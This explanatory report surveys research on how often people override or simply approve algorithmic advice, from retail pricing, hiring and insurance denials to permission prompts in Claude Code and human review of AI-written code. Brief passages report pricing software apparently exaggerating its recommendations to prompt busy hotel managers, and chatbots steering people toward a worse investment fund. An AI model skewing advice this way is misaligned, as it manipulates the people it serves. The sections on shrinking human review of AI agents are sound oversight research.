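The overrides raised profit on new products by more than 23 per cent. But they lowered profit on mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. If new products had brought in a tenth of profits, for example, the overrides must have lowered profit on everything else by about 9 per cent.

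The buyers had a source of information about new parts that the software lacked. Car dealers do most repairs on cars under warranty and buy the parts directly from the manufacturers, who therefore know early on which parts are failing. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers often discuss this with their suppliers. For older parts, the sales history already contains most of what a supplier could tell buyers.

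The buyers also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Stores in this business sell their stock only about once a year, so a buyer who wrongly kept a slow product on the shelf would not find out for a long time.

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, the software sets prices itself and managers step in only if they disagree. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that human overrides accounted for about 7 per cent of daily prices. That is far below the rates at Zara and the car parts retailer, but it does not show that Zalando's managers trusted their software more. A category contains about 39,000 products on average, and a price counts as accepted even if the manager never looked at it.

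A manager at Zalando can override the software's price only by lowering it, and the discount applies in every country, even though the software prices each country separately. Pricing managers then approve the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only that the overall discount level is acceptable.

In the first of two experiments, Zalando took the worse half of the overrides, judged by its own forecast of profit margins, and blocked a random selection of them for 15 days. Blocking raised prices by 30 per cent, cut revenue by 60 per cent and increased profit by 237 per cent. The profit increase was so large partly because profit was low with the overrides in place, when some of these products were losing money.

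The second experiment ran for 13 days in eight countries and covered about 650,000 products. This time, Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group. Among products with an override, revenue fell by 38 per cent, and profit did not change significantly. The average again combined opposite effects. Blocking the half of the overrides with the better forecasts reduced profit, and blocking the other half seemed to raise it, although the increase was not statistically significant.

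Two weeks may be too short to judge a discount. Zalando's category managers often cut prices to clear stock that is selling badly, and the cost of unsold clothes may appear only at the end of the season. The overrides might therefore have looked better in a longer trial. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, though they report results both for and against its software.

### Hiring against the test

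Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay of new employees by about a quarter. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training.

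Hoffman and colleagues then compared managers who usually followed the ratings with managers who often made exceptions by hiring someone over an applicant with a better colour. The data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began. To allow for differences between groups of applicants, the researchers divided each manager's number of exceptions by the largest number possible.

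Suppose 10 green, 6 yellow and 4 red applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. Hiring the yellow applicant ahead of the seven remaining greens counts as seven exceptions. The maximum is 64, which would result from hiring all four reds ahead of the other 16 applicants. The exception rate is therefore 7/64, or 11 per cent, although one hire in four went against the test. This means the firms' average exception rate of 22 per cent can't be compared directly with the override rates in other studies.

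Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when the applicants had similar test scores. Exceptions could come from private information, for example if an applicant did well in the interview, but if that were the only reason, these managers should have ended up with better employees. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

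The managers might have been accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity, but the researchers found no sign of this in the firms that recorded output per hour. A more serious problem is that the data record who was hired but not who received an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after the green ones turned the job down therefore appears to have ignored the test. An unattractive workplace would produce more of these false exceptions and also lose staff faster. The researchers compared managers at the same location to reduce this problem but could not eliminate it.

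### What college advisers knew

College advisers, unlike hiring managers, may talk to the same person for years. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who used software that estimated each student's academic risk. The university had randomly assigned 520 new students to an intensive advising programme with this software and 517 to ordinary advising. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with the students in the programme and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as correcting a course schedule or sending the student to an instructor.

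The log contains no override rate. The software produced only a risk score, and the researchers could not obtain the old scores, so they can't tell when the advisers departed from the software. They can tell only whether the advisers seemed to use information the software lacked.

Their test compares students who look alike in the university's records but whom an adviser treated differently, for example by sending only some of them to career counselling. If the two groups later differ in their grades or in whether they stay enrolled, the adviser may have been responding to something the records did not show. Five kinds of help passed this test, and the researchers estimate that about two in three of the advisers' actions were plausibly targeted in this way. In written comments, advisers mentioned students' money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans.

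This is evidence that the advisers had private information, but weaker evidence that using it helped. An adviser who hears that a student is failing and suggests a visit to the instructor would pass the test even if the visit did no good. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data of this kind cannot establish whether using the information helped. Some of the five results may also be due to chance, since testing 20 kinds of help at the 5 per cent level would produce about one false positive on average.

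The programme as a whole raised students' grades and increased their six-year graduation rate by 7 per cent. But it combined software, specially trained advisers and regular reviews of each student's plan, so the gains can't be credited to any one of them. Ten other institutions ran the same programme without a significant effect, which may mean that the advisers mattered more than the software.

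### Which overrides helped

| Setting | How often people departed from the software | What the departures did |
|---|---|---|
| Car parts | 71% of suggestions | Lowered profit by 5.77% overall, but raised it on new products |
| Zalando | 7% of daily prices | No clear effect on profit overall; the better half raised it |
| Hiring | 22% of possible exceptions, on average | Employees left sooner under managers who made more exceptions |
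| Zara, winter 2010 | 39% (own stores), 54% (franchises) | No experiment; revenue later rose along with adherence |

How often managers override the software does not show whether overriding helps. Overrides helped when the manager knew something about a product that was missing from the software's data, as the car parts buyers did with new parts. The same buyers lost money when they overrode the software on parts with a long sales history. A company could therefore decide in advance which kinds of case to leave to its managers. For the car parts retailer, Kushwaha and Kesavan suggested that buyers might choose the products and the software might allocate them to stores.

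Overrides did harm when managers replaced detailed advice with a simple rule. Zalando's managers might be right that a coat was going out of fashion, but they applied one discount to every country and so discarded the software's information about each market. Zara's managers were trying to clear stock, although the company wanted revenue.

Inconsistency may also have contributed. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* describes an experiment at an aluminium retailer in which each salesperson received price recommendations from a model trained on that person's past prices. The model had no information that the salesperson lacked. Huelden and colleagues report that recommendations of this kind raised profits, which suggests that the salespeople did better when they applied their own judgment more consistently. The weaker bail judges likewise did worse than a model of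 their own decisions.

Zalando's forecast could predict which overrides would be good before they took effect. This is useful, but it also makes the good overrides weaker evidence that managers knew something the software didn't. Zalando limits how far its software can change a price in one week, and managers can exceed that limit. The researchers think some profitable overrides were deeper price cuts that the software's own forecast supported but the limit prevented. A firm that approved only the overrides its software rated highly might also block a manager who had noticed something the forecast had missed.

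### Hotel managers and exaggerated advice

Among hotel managers in one study, failing to act on price recommendations was a bigger problem than overriding them. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023; published in *Management Science* in January 2026), analysed almost 6 million daily observations from nine hotels, most of them at holiday resorts, that received recommendations from an outside company. The recommended price for a given room and date changed about once a week, but managers changed the actual price only about once every 35 days.

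When managers changed a price, they matched the recommendation exactly about 67 per cent of the time. The figure was 84 per cent in the main sample, which covers cases where the old price had matched the old recommendation. Managers received five recommendations for each price change they made, so they adopted only about 13 to 17 per cent of all recommendations. The company's acceptance rate therefore depends on whether it is calculated per price change or per recommendation.

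Managers also copied the recommendation more often when the recommended change was larger, and did so 95 per cent of the time when the recommendation had moved by more than 10 per cent. The researchers suggest that a large gap gets the attention of managers who are otherwise too busy to look at prices. Accepting takes one click, while entering another price means opening a second screen, so they accept.

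When managers set their own price, they moved it by about 0.72 per cent for every 1 per cent change in the recommendation. Garcia and colleagues infer that the managers expected the advice to be exaggerated. The software's supplier advertises its customers' revenue gains, so it wants hotels to update prices often, and a bigger suggested change is more likely to prompt a busy manager to act. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the software overstates the change by a factor of about 1.2.

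For example, suppose a room is priced at €100, and the software estimates that the best price is €110 but recommends €112. A manager who copies the recommendation charges €2 too much, while one who allows for the exaggeration and charges €110 is logged as overriding the advice.

The researchers inferred the exaggeration, since they could not examine the software. Their model assumes managers judge the bias correctly. Managers who gave the advice too little weight, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did, would also have moved their prices by less than recommended.

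The researchers also used their model to estimate what would happen if the software set the prices itself. Under the existing arrangement, the hotels' losses from wrong prices were 1 to 2 per cent lower than if nobody had changed a price. Letting the software set prices would cut the losses by 4 to 36 per cent, depending on the hotel, and about four-fifths of the gain would come from changing prices more often. These estimates come from a simulation, and the hotels were small family businesses where pricing was a minor part of the manager's week.

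### Advice for people who will follow only part of it

Exaggeration is one way to adjust advice to the person receiving it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet work out a more general approach, which they call adherence-aware recommendation. They assume that a person follows the software with probability *θ* and otherwise does what they would usually do:

actual behaviour = *θ* × recommendation + (1 − *θ*) × usual practice

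Adding numbers to the earlier example of the shop with empty shelves shows how the best recommendation changes with *θ*.

Suppose the software advises the shop on Monday whether to sell off its old stock, and on Thursday whether to order a new collection. The manager usually keeps the old stock and orders nothing, which earns £10,000. Selling all the old stock earns £16,000 if the manager then orders the new collection, but £4,000 otherwise, because the shelves stay empty. Selling half earns £13,000 with the order and £10,500 without it. The table shows the expected profit from recommending each Monday action followed by a Thursday order, if the manager decides separately each day whether to follow the recommendation.

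| Monday recommendation | Always followed (*θ* = 1) | Followed 80% of the time | Followed 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell everything | £16,000 | £12,880 | £9,520 |
| Sell half | £13,000 | £12,000 | £10,600 |
| Keep the stock | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |

For a manager who follows 40 per cent of the advice, recommending the best plan is worse than giving no advice. The software should recommend selling half, even though selling everything would be best if the manager always followed the advice. With these numbers, selling everything becomes the better recommendation only when *θ* is above about 68 per cent.

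An acceptance rate therefore depends partly on what the designers decided to recommend. Software that always recommended keeping the stock would have a 100 per cent acceptance rate with this manager on Mondays without changing any decisions. If a company rewarded its software team for high acceptance, the team could reach the target by recommending what managers already do.

Designers also can't simply use the acceptance rate *A* as *θ*, because usual practice already matches the advice in a share *B* of cases. Since *A* = *θ* + (1 − *θ*) × *B*:

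*θ* = (*A* − *B*) / (1 − *B*)

This is also the share of disagreements that the advice removes, about one in five in the Dane County bail trial. A designer who instead used the judge's acceptance rate of 75.5 per cent would greatly overestimate how closely the judge followed the advice, and might choose a plan that works only if people carry out every step.

Designers can also improve advice by predicting when people will override it. At Alibaba, researchers changed the recommended box for orders that warehouse workers were more than 50 per cent likely to pack their own way. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that overrides fell by 19.3 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent. The shorter packing time shows that the new advice was more useful. Fewer overrides alone would not show this, because the new recommendations might only have matched what workers already did.

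## Sign-off records from boards, insurers and users of AI agents

Company directors, insurers' doctors and programmers who use AI agents make many decisions by signing off, and approval is the default, as it was for the hotel managers who accepted a recommended price with one click. Directors in one study backed 97.5 per cent of their chief executives' proposals, and users of one AI programming agent approve 97 per cent of its requests. The directors discussed most of the proposals they approved, but nobody knows how many of the requests the programmers read.

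### How directors vote

Board minutes are usually secret. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses the complete minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover one year per company between 2007 and 2009. For each agenda item, the researchers recorded whether the directors followed the chief executive's proposal, asked for more information or took an initiative of their own.

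The boards made 1,422 decisions and received 1,037 updates that needed no vote. One passage of the working paper swaps these two counts, but the votes by topic add up to 1,422. The boards voted against the chief executive in 0.9 per cent of decisions and partly against in another 1.5 per cent, or about 35 decisions in total. In 99 per cent of cases they had only one proposal to consider. The working paper's abstract gives a disagreement rate of 3.3 per cent, which is the average share of votes that were not unanimous. The journal version, *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013), gives 2.5 per cent.

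About a quarter of the decisions were formalities, such as approving the last meeting's minutes. Excluding these raises the disagreement rate only to about 3.1 per cent. Directors disagreed most often about finance and personnel (4.5 per cent each) and, apart from formalities, least often about business issues (1 per cent).

Directors were more active than their votes suggest. In the average company, they asked for more information on 8 per cent of items, with a range from 1 to 21 per cent. They made small changes to the proposal on 4.7 per cent of items and took a larger part in deciding what to do on 3.4 per cent. In 63 per cent of meetings, directors did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive.

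The votes don't show most of this activity. The boards took 228 initiatives but disagreed with the chief executive in only about 35 decisions, so at least 190 initiatives ended in agreement or concerned items that never came to a vote. When a board revised the details of a lease and then approved it, for example, the researchers counted that as a minor initiative.

### Scrutiny before the vote

Two of the companies asked their boards to approve costly early retirement plans. One board approved its plan almost at once after seeing only the total cost, without learning what that included. The other asked for a cost breakdown, the criteria for choosing who could retire and a list of the professions the company would hire from, and approved the plan only at its next meeting. Both votes count as agreement with the chief executive.

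Directors can also change a proposal before they vote on it. Suppose the directors would reject ten of a chief executive's 100 proposals, but the chief executive hears about nine of the objections in advance and rewrites those proposals to address them. The minutes will show one rejection in 100, although the directors changed ten decisions. A passive board that objected to only one proposal would have the same voting record.

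Most of the scrutiny in the Israeli companies took place in committees. The odds of a vote against the chief executive were about a quarter as high in a full board meeting as in a committee meeting, after adjusting for attendance and the directors' backgrounds. The boards also briefly ratified 58 committee decisions without asking for more information about any of them.

But agreement can also mean that the directors gave in. At two companies, the board thought the proposed annual budget was much too high. One board demanded a new budget with large cuts, which the researchers coded as disagreement. The other approved the original budget after the chief executive said its interference verged on a vote of no confidence. Some major decisions never came to a vote. One chief executive chose a new strategic partner and told the board afterwards, leaving it to approve only the legal papers.

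The minutes leave out private conversations between directors and the chief executive. The companies were also unusual, because the government wholly owned nine of the 11 and ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors at private companies to be more active, but they note that interview studies of large listed companies also found directors reluctant to confront the chief executive.

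Directors' main power over a chief executive is dismissal. Four of the 11 companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive that year, and in at least two cases the board forced out someone who appeared to leave voluntarily. A board may approve nearly every proposal because it has already made the more important decision about who makes them.

### Batches of denials at Cigna

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, uses a system called PxDx to check claims for cheap tests and treatments. PxDx compares the procedure with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is not on Cigna's approved list, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the denial in a batch with many others.

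According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through its PxDx system over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Every month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

In a 2014 presentation, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx system. At the time, it was paying every claim for the test without looking at the patient's file, because checking a small claim could cost more than paying it. Officials estimated that PxDx would deny 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Patient files would still go unread, but many claims that Cigna had been paying would be denied.

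Former employees gave ProPublica accounts consistent with the documents. One doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials. Alan Muney, who helped design the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended PxDx as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays for the care but do not stop patients from receiving it.

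Patients then sued. Their complaint repeats the 1.2-second figure as an allegation, which adds no independent evidence. The judge found in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. Courthouse News reports that he let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. Judges generally assume at this stage that a complaint's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how the doctors worked.

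In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about the 1.2 seconds and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using PxDx for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, including to decide whether some services were medically necessary. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that the plaintiffs asked the court in October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people.

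Nobody has published how many denials Cigna's doctors refused to sign, so their override rate cannot be compared with rates in other settings. The time they spent per claim is more informative. If the documents are accurate, it was 1.2 seconds, which is too short to open a patient's file. The researchers who timed responses to catheter alerts in Singapore doubted that physicians could assess even a short message in under a second.

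### Length-of-stay targets at naviHealth

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, manages patients' care after they leave hospital, on behalf of private insurers that provide Medicare benefits to older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home for rehabilitation.

The news organisation STAT obtained documents about how staff were expected to use these estimates. Ars Technica reports that managers told staff in 2022 to keep stays within 3 per cent of the predicted number of days, and narrowed the target to 1 per cent in 2023. Case managers who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. One told STAT that she lost her job for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), the company's physician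 reviewers deferred to the algorithm when employees argued for a longer stay.

STAT's reporters, Ross and Herman, describe a patient for whom the software predicted 16.6 days. Two days before the company stopped paying, a medical director cited that figure in arguing that she no longer qualified for coverage. One per cent of 16.6 days is about four hours, so a case manager could hardly meet a 1% target for each patient. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* describes it as an overall target. If so, a manager with 50 similar patients would have had about eight extra days to share among them.

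The *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. Complaint* (2023), filed against UnitedHealth, alleges that the company used the 1 per cent target to deliberately limit employees' discretion. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News (*Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*) that the company does not use the algorithm to make coverage decisions and that its predictions "are estimates only".

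On its own, an estimate of 16.6 days is only a score, but staff who can lose their jobs for departing from it have to treat it as a recommendation. A high rate of agreement with the software would then show that the threat worked, but it would be poor evidence that case managers thought the estimates were right.

### Profiles of the unemployed in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could receive, according to GISWatch. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software scored the answers to 24 questions. It took eight of the answers, such as the person's age and education, from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest. HIIG, a German research institute, reports that 2 per cent of people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in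 the second and 33 per cent in the third. People in the third were less likely to get help.

A counsellor could change the profile, but the software recorded the change and the counsellor was supposed to type a justification. Accepting the profile created no such record and needed no justification. US immigration officers similarly had to explain only their disagreements with the software.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent said the system should change. So counsellors who left a profile unchanged may have thought it was wrong but not worth the trouble of correcting.

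Counsellors entered 16 of the 24 answers, so one who expected an unhelpful profile could also have disagreed by recording an answer differently to get another result. The software would have logged this as an acceptance. There is no direct evidence of how often this happened, although HIIG says that unemployed people tried to game the system.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code for the user. By default, it originally asked for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic suggests that approval can become a habit, but says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reader would approve too.

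Users can also let the agent run without asking for approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an Anthropic study from early 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring Agent Autonomy*, a set of notes on the study and a weaker source, gives a figure of more than 40 per cent for people who had used the tool about 750 times. It adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent, up from 5. Some of them may have switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole.

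Anthropic attributes the rise in automatic approval to growing trust, but it acknowledges in the study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may have been changing a default setting to suit themselves. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged more than four a day. People who disliked the tool had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number.

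Automatic approval also distorts the 97 per cent figure, because users who turn it on no longer receive prompts. If half of all users approve 99 per cent of prompts, the other half approve 95 per cent, and both groups receive the same number of prompts, the overall rate is 97 per cent. If the first half then switch to automatic approval, the rate falls to 95 per cent, even though the remaining users are no more careful than before.

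Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default on most of its plans. Users who never open the settings will now count as approving automatically, when previously they would have counted as checking each action.

### Who reads AI-written code

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its developers to double their output. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

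At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer was producing about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before. If the two sets of figures describe the same period, then for every 100 pull requests before the change, 89 of them reviewed by people, there were now 180, about 122 of them reviewed by people. The number that people reviewed had risen by over a third, but the number that no person reviewed had risen from 11 to 58. The researchers conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human reviewers, who did not work any faster.

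This shift did not show in the approval rate. After adjustment for author, month and size, AI-written pull requests were accepted as often as others, although they changed about 56 per cent more lines. They also received about 9 per cent more comments from people and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance. The reviewers who did look at AI-written code seem to have examined it properly.

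If reviewers had become too lenient, developers would probably have had to undo a larger share of the accepted changes. Reversals per developer grew 1.4 times, more slowly than pull requests, so the rate per pull request fell by about a fifth. This is reassuring about the quality of the code, but reversals reflect only the faults that someone has noticed, and faults in the newest code have had the least time to appear.

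*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and this share hardly changed over the period. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the researchers weight the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it.

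The heaviest users of automation, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", had the fewest reviews. Their review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. They were already well below the 80 per cent norm in early 2024, so AI explains only part of their difference from the norm.

### How the settings compare

| Setting | Volume | Time per decision | Cost of refusing | Later checks |
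|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli boards | About 6 items per meeting | About 2 pages of minutes per item | Conflict with the chief executive | Company results and later meetings |
| Cigna | Over 300,000 denials in two months | 1.2 seconds (Cigna denies this) | Opening the patient's file | Patients' appeals |
| naviHealth | No figure | No figure | Possible dismissal | Lawsuit |
| Polish job centres | One profile per person | One interview | A recorded justification | Complaints and a constitutional challenge |
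| Claude Code | One prompt per action, under the old default | No figure | Delay to the user's own work | Testing and code review |
| Code review at one company | 1.8 times the earlier number | 20% longer for AI-written code | Delay to a colleague's work | Reversal of faulty changes |

The volume of decisions does not predict the approval rate, since directors with six items on the agenda approved as large a share as programmers who were prompted for every action. Volume seems to have more influence on whether anyone reviews the decisions. The software company's reviewers spent longer on AI-written changes but let more changes through without any human review, and Cigna's doctors signed in batches. Skipping review and signing in batches would not lower an approval rate, so a manager who monitored only that rate would miss both.

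Refusing is harder than approving in all of these settings, but the consequences fall on different people. A director who objects risks an argument, while a naviHealth case manager risked losing their job. Programmers have a reason to read the prompt that an insurer's doctor does not, because refusing a risky command protects their own work, whereas the doctor's mistakes harm the patient.

Later checks also vary in how many mistakes they can find. Faulty code tends to cause problems for the people who approved it, and they can reverse it. But Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PxDx denial. If one in five of the 17,800 denied claims for the nerve test were wrong, that would be 3,560 mistakes a year. At a 5 per cent appeal rate, Cigna would receive appeals against 178 of them.

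## What the records predict about executives who receive AI recommendations

No company seems to have published a log of what its senior executives do with AI-written recommendations, so predictions have to rest on a few experiments, some surveys and the records from other jobs. Those records support opposite predictions. Bail judges in Kentucky and Utah rejected about half of the recommendations they received, while company directors and the users of one AI programming agent approved about 97 per cent of what they were asked to approve.

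### Experiments with managers and executives

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment reported in *Harvard Business Review*. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent price chart for the chipmaker Nvidia and privately forecast its share price a month ahead. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to discuss the forecast in small groups and others to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and everyone forecast again afterward. On average, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts were $5.11 higher than its first, and the discussion group's were $2.20 lower. The second forecasts were less accurate than the first in the ChatGPT group and more accurate in the discussion group.

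The executives clearly did not ignore the chatbot. But the results don't show how often they accepted its advice, because they compare each group's forecasts with its own earlier ones, not with what ChatGPT said. There was no group of executives working alone, so the $7.31 gap between the groups combines the effect of ChatGPT with the effect of talking to colleagues. The accuracy result is weaker still, because every forecast was for the same share, Nvidia, and the ChatGPT group would have looked more accurate if the price had risen sharply. The version of ChatGPT they used also had no current market data.

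Two older studies gave senior executives an actual recommendation, though the money involved was imaginary. In one, executives read that an AI system had recommended investing in a new technology, then said how likely they were to invest and how much. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* reports that executives who usually postpone decisions were happy to delegate to the AI, while more rational decision-makers were reluctant to lose autonomy. According to ESCP Business School's *To successfully integrate AI into strategic decision-making processes*, some invested up to 18 per cent more than others on identical advice. In the other study, *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior executives a written scenario about research spending and concluded that AI advice affects their choices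 and skews how they see the results.

In December 2024, 976 managers recruited online for *Beyond Black Boxes* planned a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They then revised their plans alone, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, or with a system of three specialised assistants built on the same model. Two experts rated the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used AI. Compared with working alone, using GPT-4o raised the rating by about 0.26 points, but using the three-assistant system made no detectable difference on average.

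Managers who used the three-assistant system raised their estimate of their plan's chance of success by 3.3 percentage points more than those who worked alone, and those who used GPT-4o by 1.7 points more. The three-assistant system raised confidence most but did not improve the average plan, although experienced managers did write better plans with it. The participants were not senior executives, having averaged four years in management, and they were improving their own plans, so the experiment does not show how executives judge a strategy that AI has written for them. The AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists register trials in advance, lists a trial due to end in May 2026 in which participants write an acquisition strategy with or without AI.

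Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes the experiment closest to everyday sign-off. Managers, directors and executives in finance and human resources had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained errors. The researchers told some of them that an AI tool had written the documents, others that an AI team member called Alex-3 had, and the rest that a human called Alex had. In the 813 usable responses, the stated author made no significant difference overall.

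However, some of the managers worked at companies that already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. In that subgroup, managers who believed they were checking Alex-3's work monitored it 16 per cent less intensively than those who believed they were checking a tool's. They also found 18 per cent fewer errors, according to *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026). Boston Consulting Group, whose research institute took part in the study, presents the 18 per cent figure as if it applied to managers in general. The effect appeared only in this subgroup, so it needs to be replicated before companies rely on it.

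### What executives say they would do

In surveys, executives report a good deal of trust in AI. In SAP's *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025), which surveyed 300 American executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 44 per cent said AI insights would lead them to override a decision they had already planned, and 38 per cent said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. SAP, which sells business software, paid Wakefield Research to conduct the survey. Henri's *The Cognitive Outsourcing Problem* cites a survey in which 62 per cent of 200 British business leaders reported using AI for most of their decisions. The research firm 3Gem conducted it for Confluent, which sells software for moving data between systems.

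Both sponsors benefit when executives seem to trust AI, and sponsors choose the questions. The 44 per cent figure also doesn't show how often executives would change their plans, since one who would change one plan in fifty could truthfully say yes. SAP's press release says that 74 per cent of executives have more confidence in AI for advice than in "family and friends", but SAP's *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025), an infographic about the same survey, says "colleagues and friends". The difference matters because it is unremarkable for an executive to prefer AI to a relative for business advice, but remarkable to prefer it to a colleague such as the finance director.

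Answers to such questions are also easy to shift. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* randomly assigned 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch different videos. Those who saw one about AI displacing workers reported intentions to adopt and promote AI that were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the bottom third. A survey taken after a week of bad news about jobs might therefore find much less enthusiasm for AI.

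Executives may also misreport how they use AI. In IMD's *Artificial confidence* (2025), Amar Bhidé of Columbia University says that chief executives "fib about their use of AI" to look forward-thinking or to sell AI products. He offers no data, and executives can face pressure to understate their use instead. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) points out that a worker who always follows AI may seem lazy, while one who rarely does may seem resistant to new technology.

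### Why executives might override freely

Executives have more freedom to reject a recommendation than almost anyone in these records. Like Kentucky's judges, and unlike the immigration officers, a chief executive has no supervisor who checks each decision. The board reviews few of those decisions, and the company may use the software only because the chief executive wanted it.

Executives also begin with firm opinions. Zara's managers kept cutting prices by their old rule after the company gave them better advice, and a senior executive may have built up such rules over decades. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), an interview study across several fields, found that people often put their professional experience ahead of AI recommendations. One participant said people are "usually more swayed by personal stories, their own interpretations, and their past experiences".

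Some of those overrides should be good. The car parts buyers did better than their software on new products, and strategic decisions are similar in that much of what matters is missing from the data. An executive may know that a rival's founder wants to retire or that two division heads will not work together, and neither fact will be in a database.

Concern for reputation is another reason to rely less on recommendations. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when a human resources evaluator could see how much they relied on them. The drop was as large as if workers whose reliance was hidden had rejected 14 per cent of the recommendations they accepted. Executives are paid for their judgment, so they may have even more reason to avoid appearing to rely on AI.

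### Why executives might approve nearly everything

The opposite prediction is that executives will usually accept AI recommendations, because most proposals reach them nearly finished. By then someone has drafted the plan, colleagues have removed the obvious mistakes, and the document ends with a request for approval. The Israeli directors received proposals in this form and seldom refused them, even though they could dismiss the chief executive.

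Written advice can also persuade people to accept a bad option. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The effect was just as strong when the researchers said the chatbot belonged to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had significantly less influence.

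Higher stakes may not improve accuracy much when people use AI. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a study in which people with access to AI answered correctly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people without it. Paying the AI users for correct answers raised their accuracy only to 16 per cent. The article also cites research at Wharton in which people accepted wrong AI answers 80 per cent of the time.

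These participants were members of the public answering questions outside their work, so they probably knew less about the subject than an executive knows about her company. But experts do not always stay sceptical. Hospital radiologists rejected far fewer of their software's positive findings in the second year than in the first.

### Five features of the job

The two predictions can be tested against the conditions that seem to have produced high or low override rates elsewhere.

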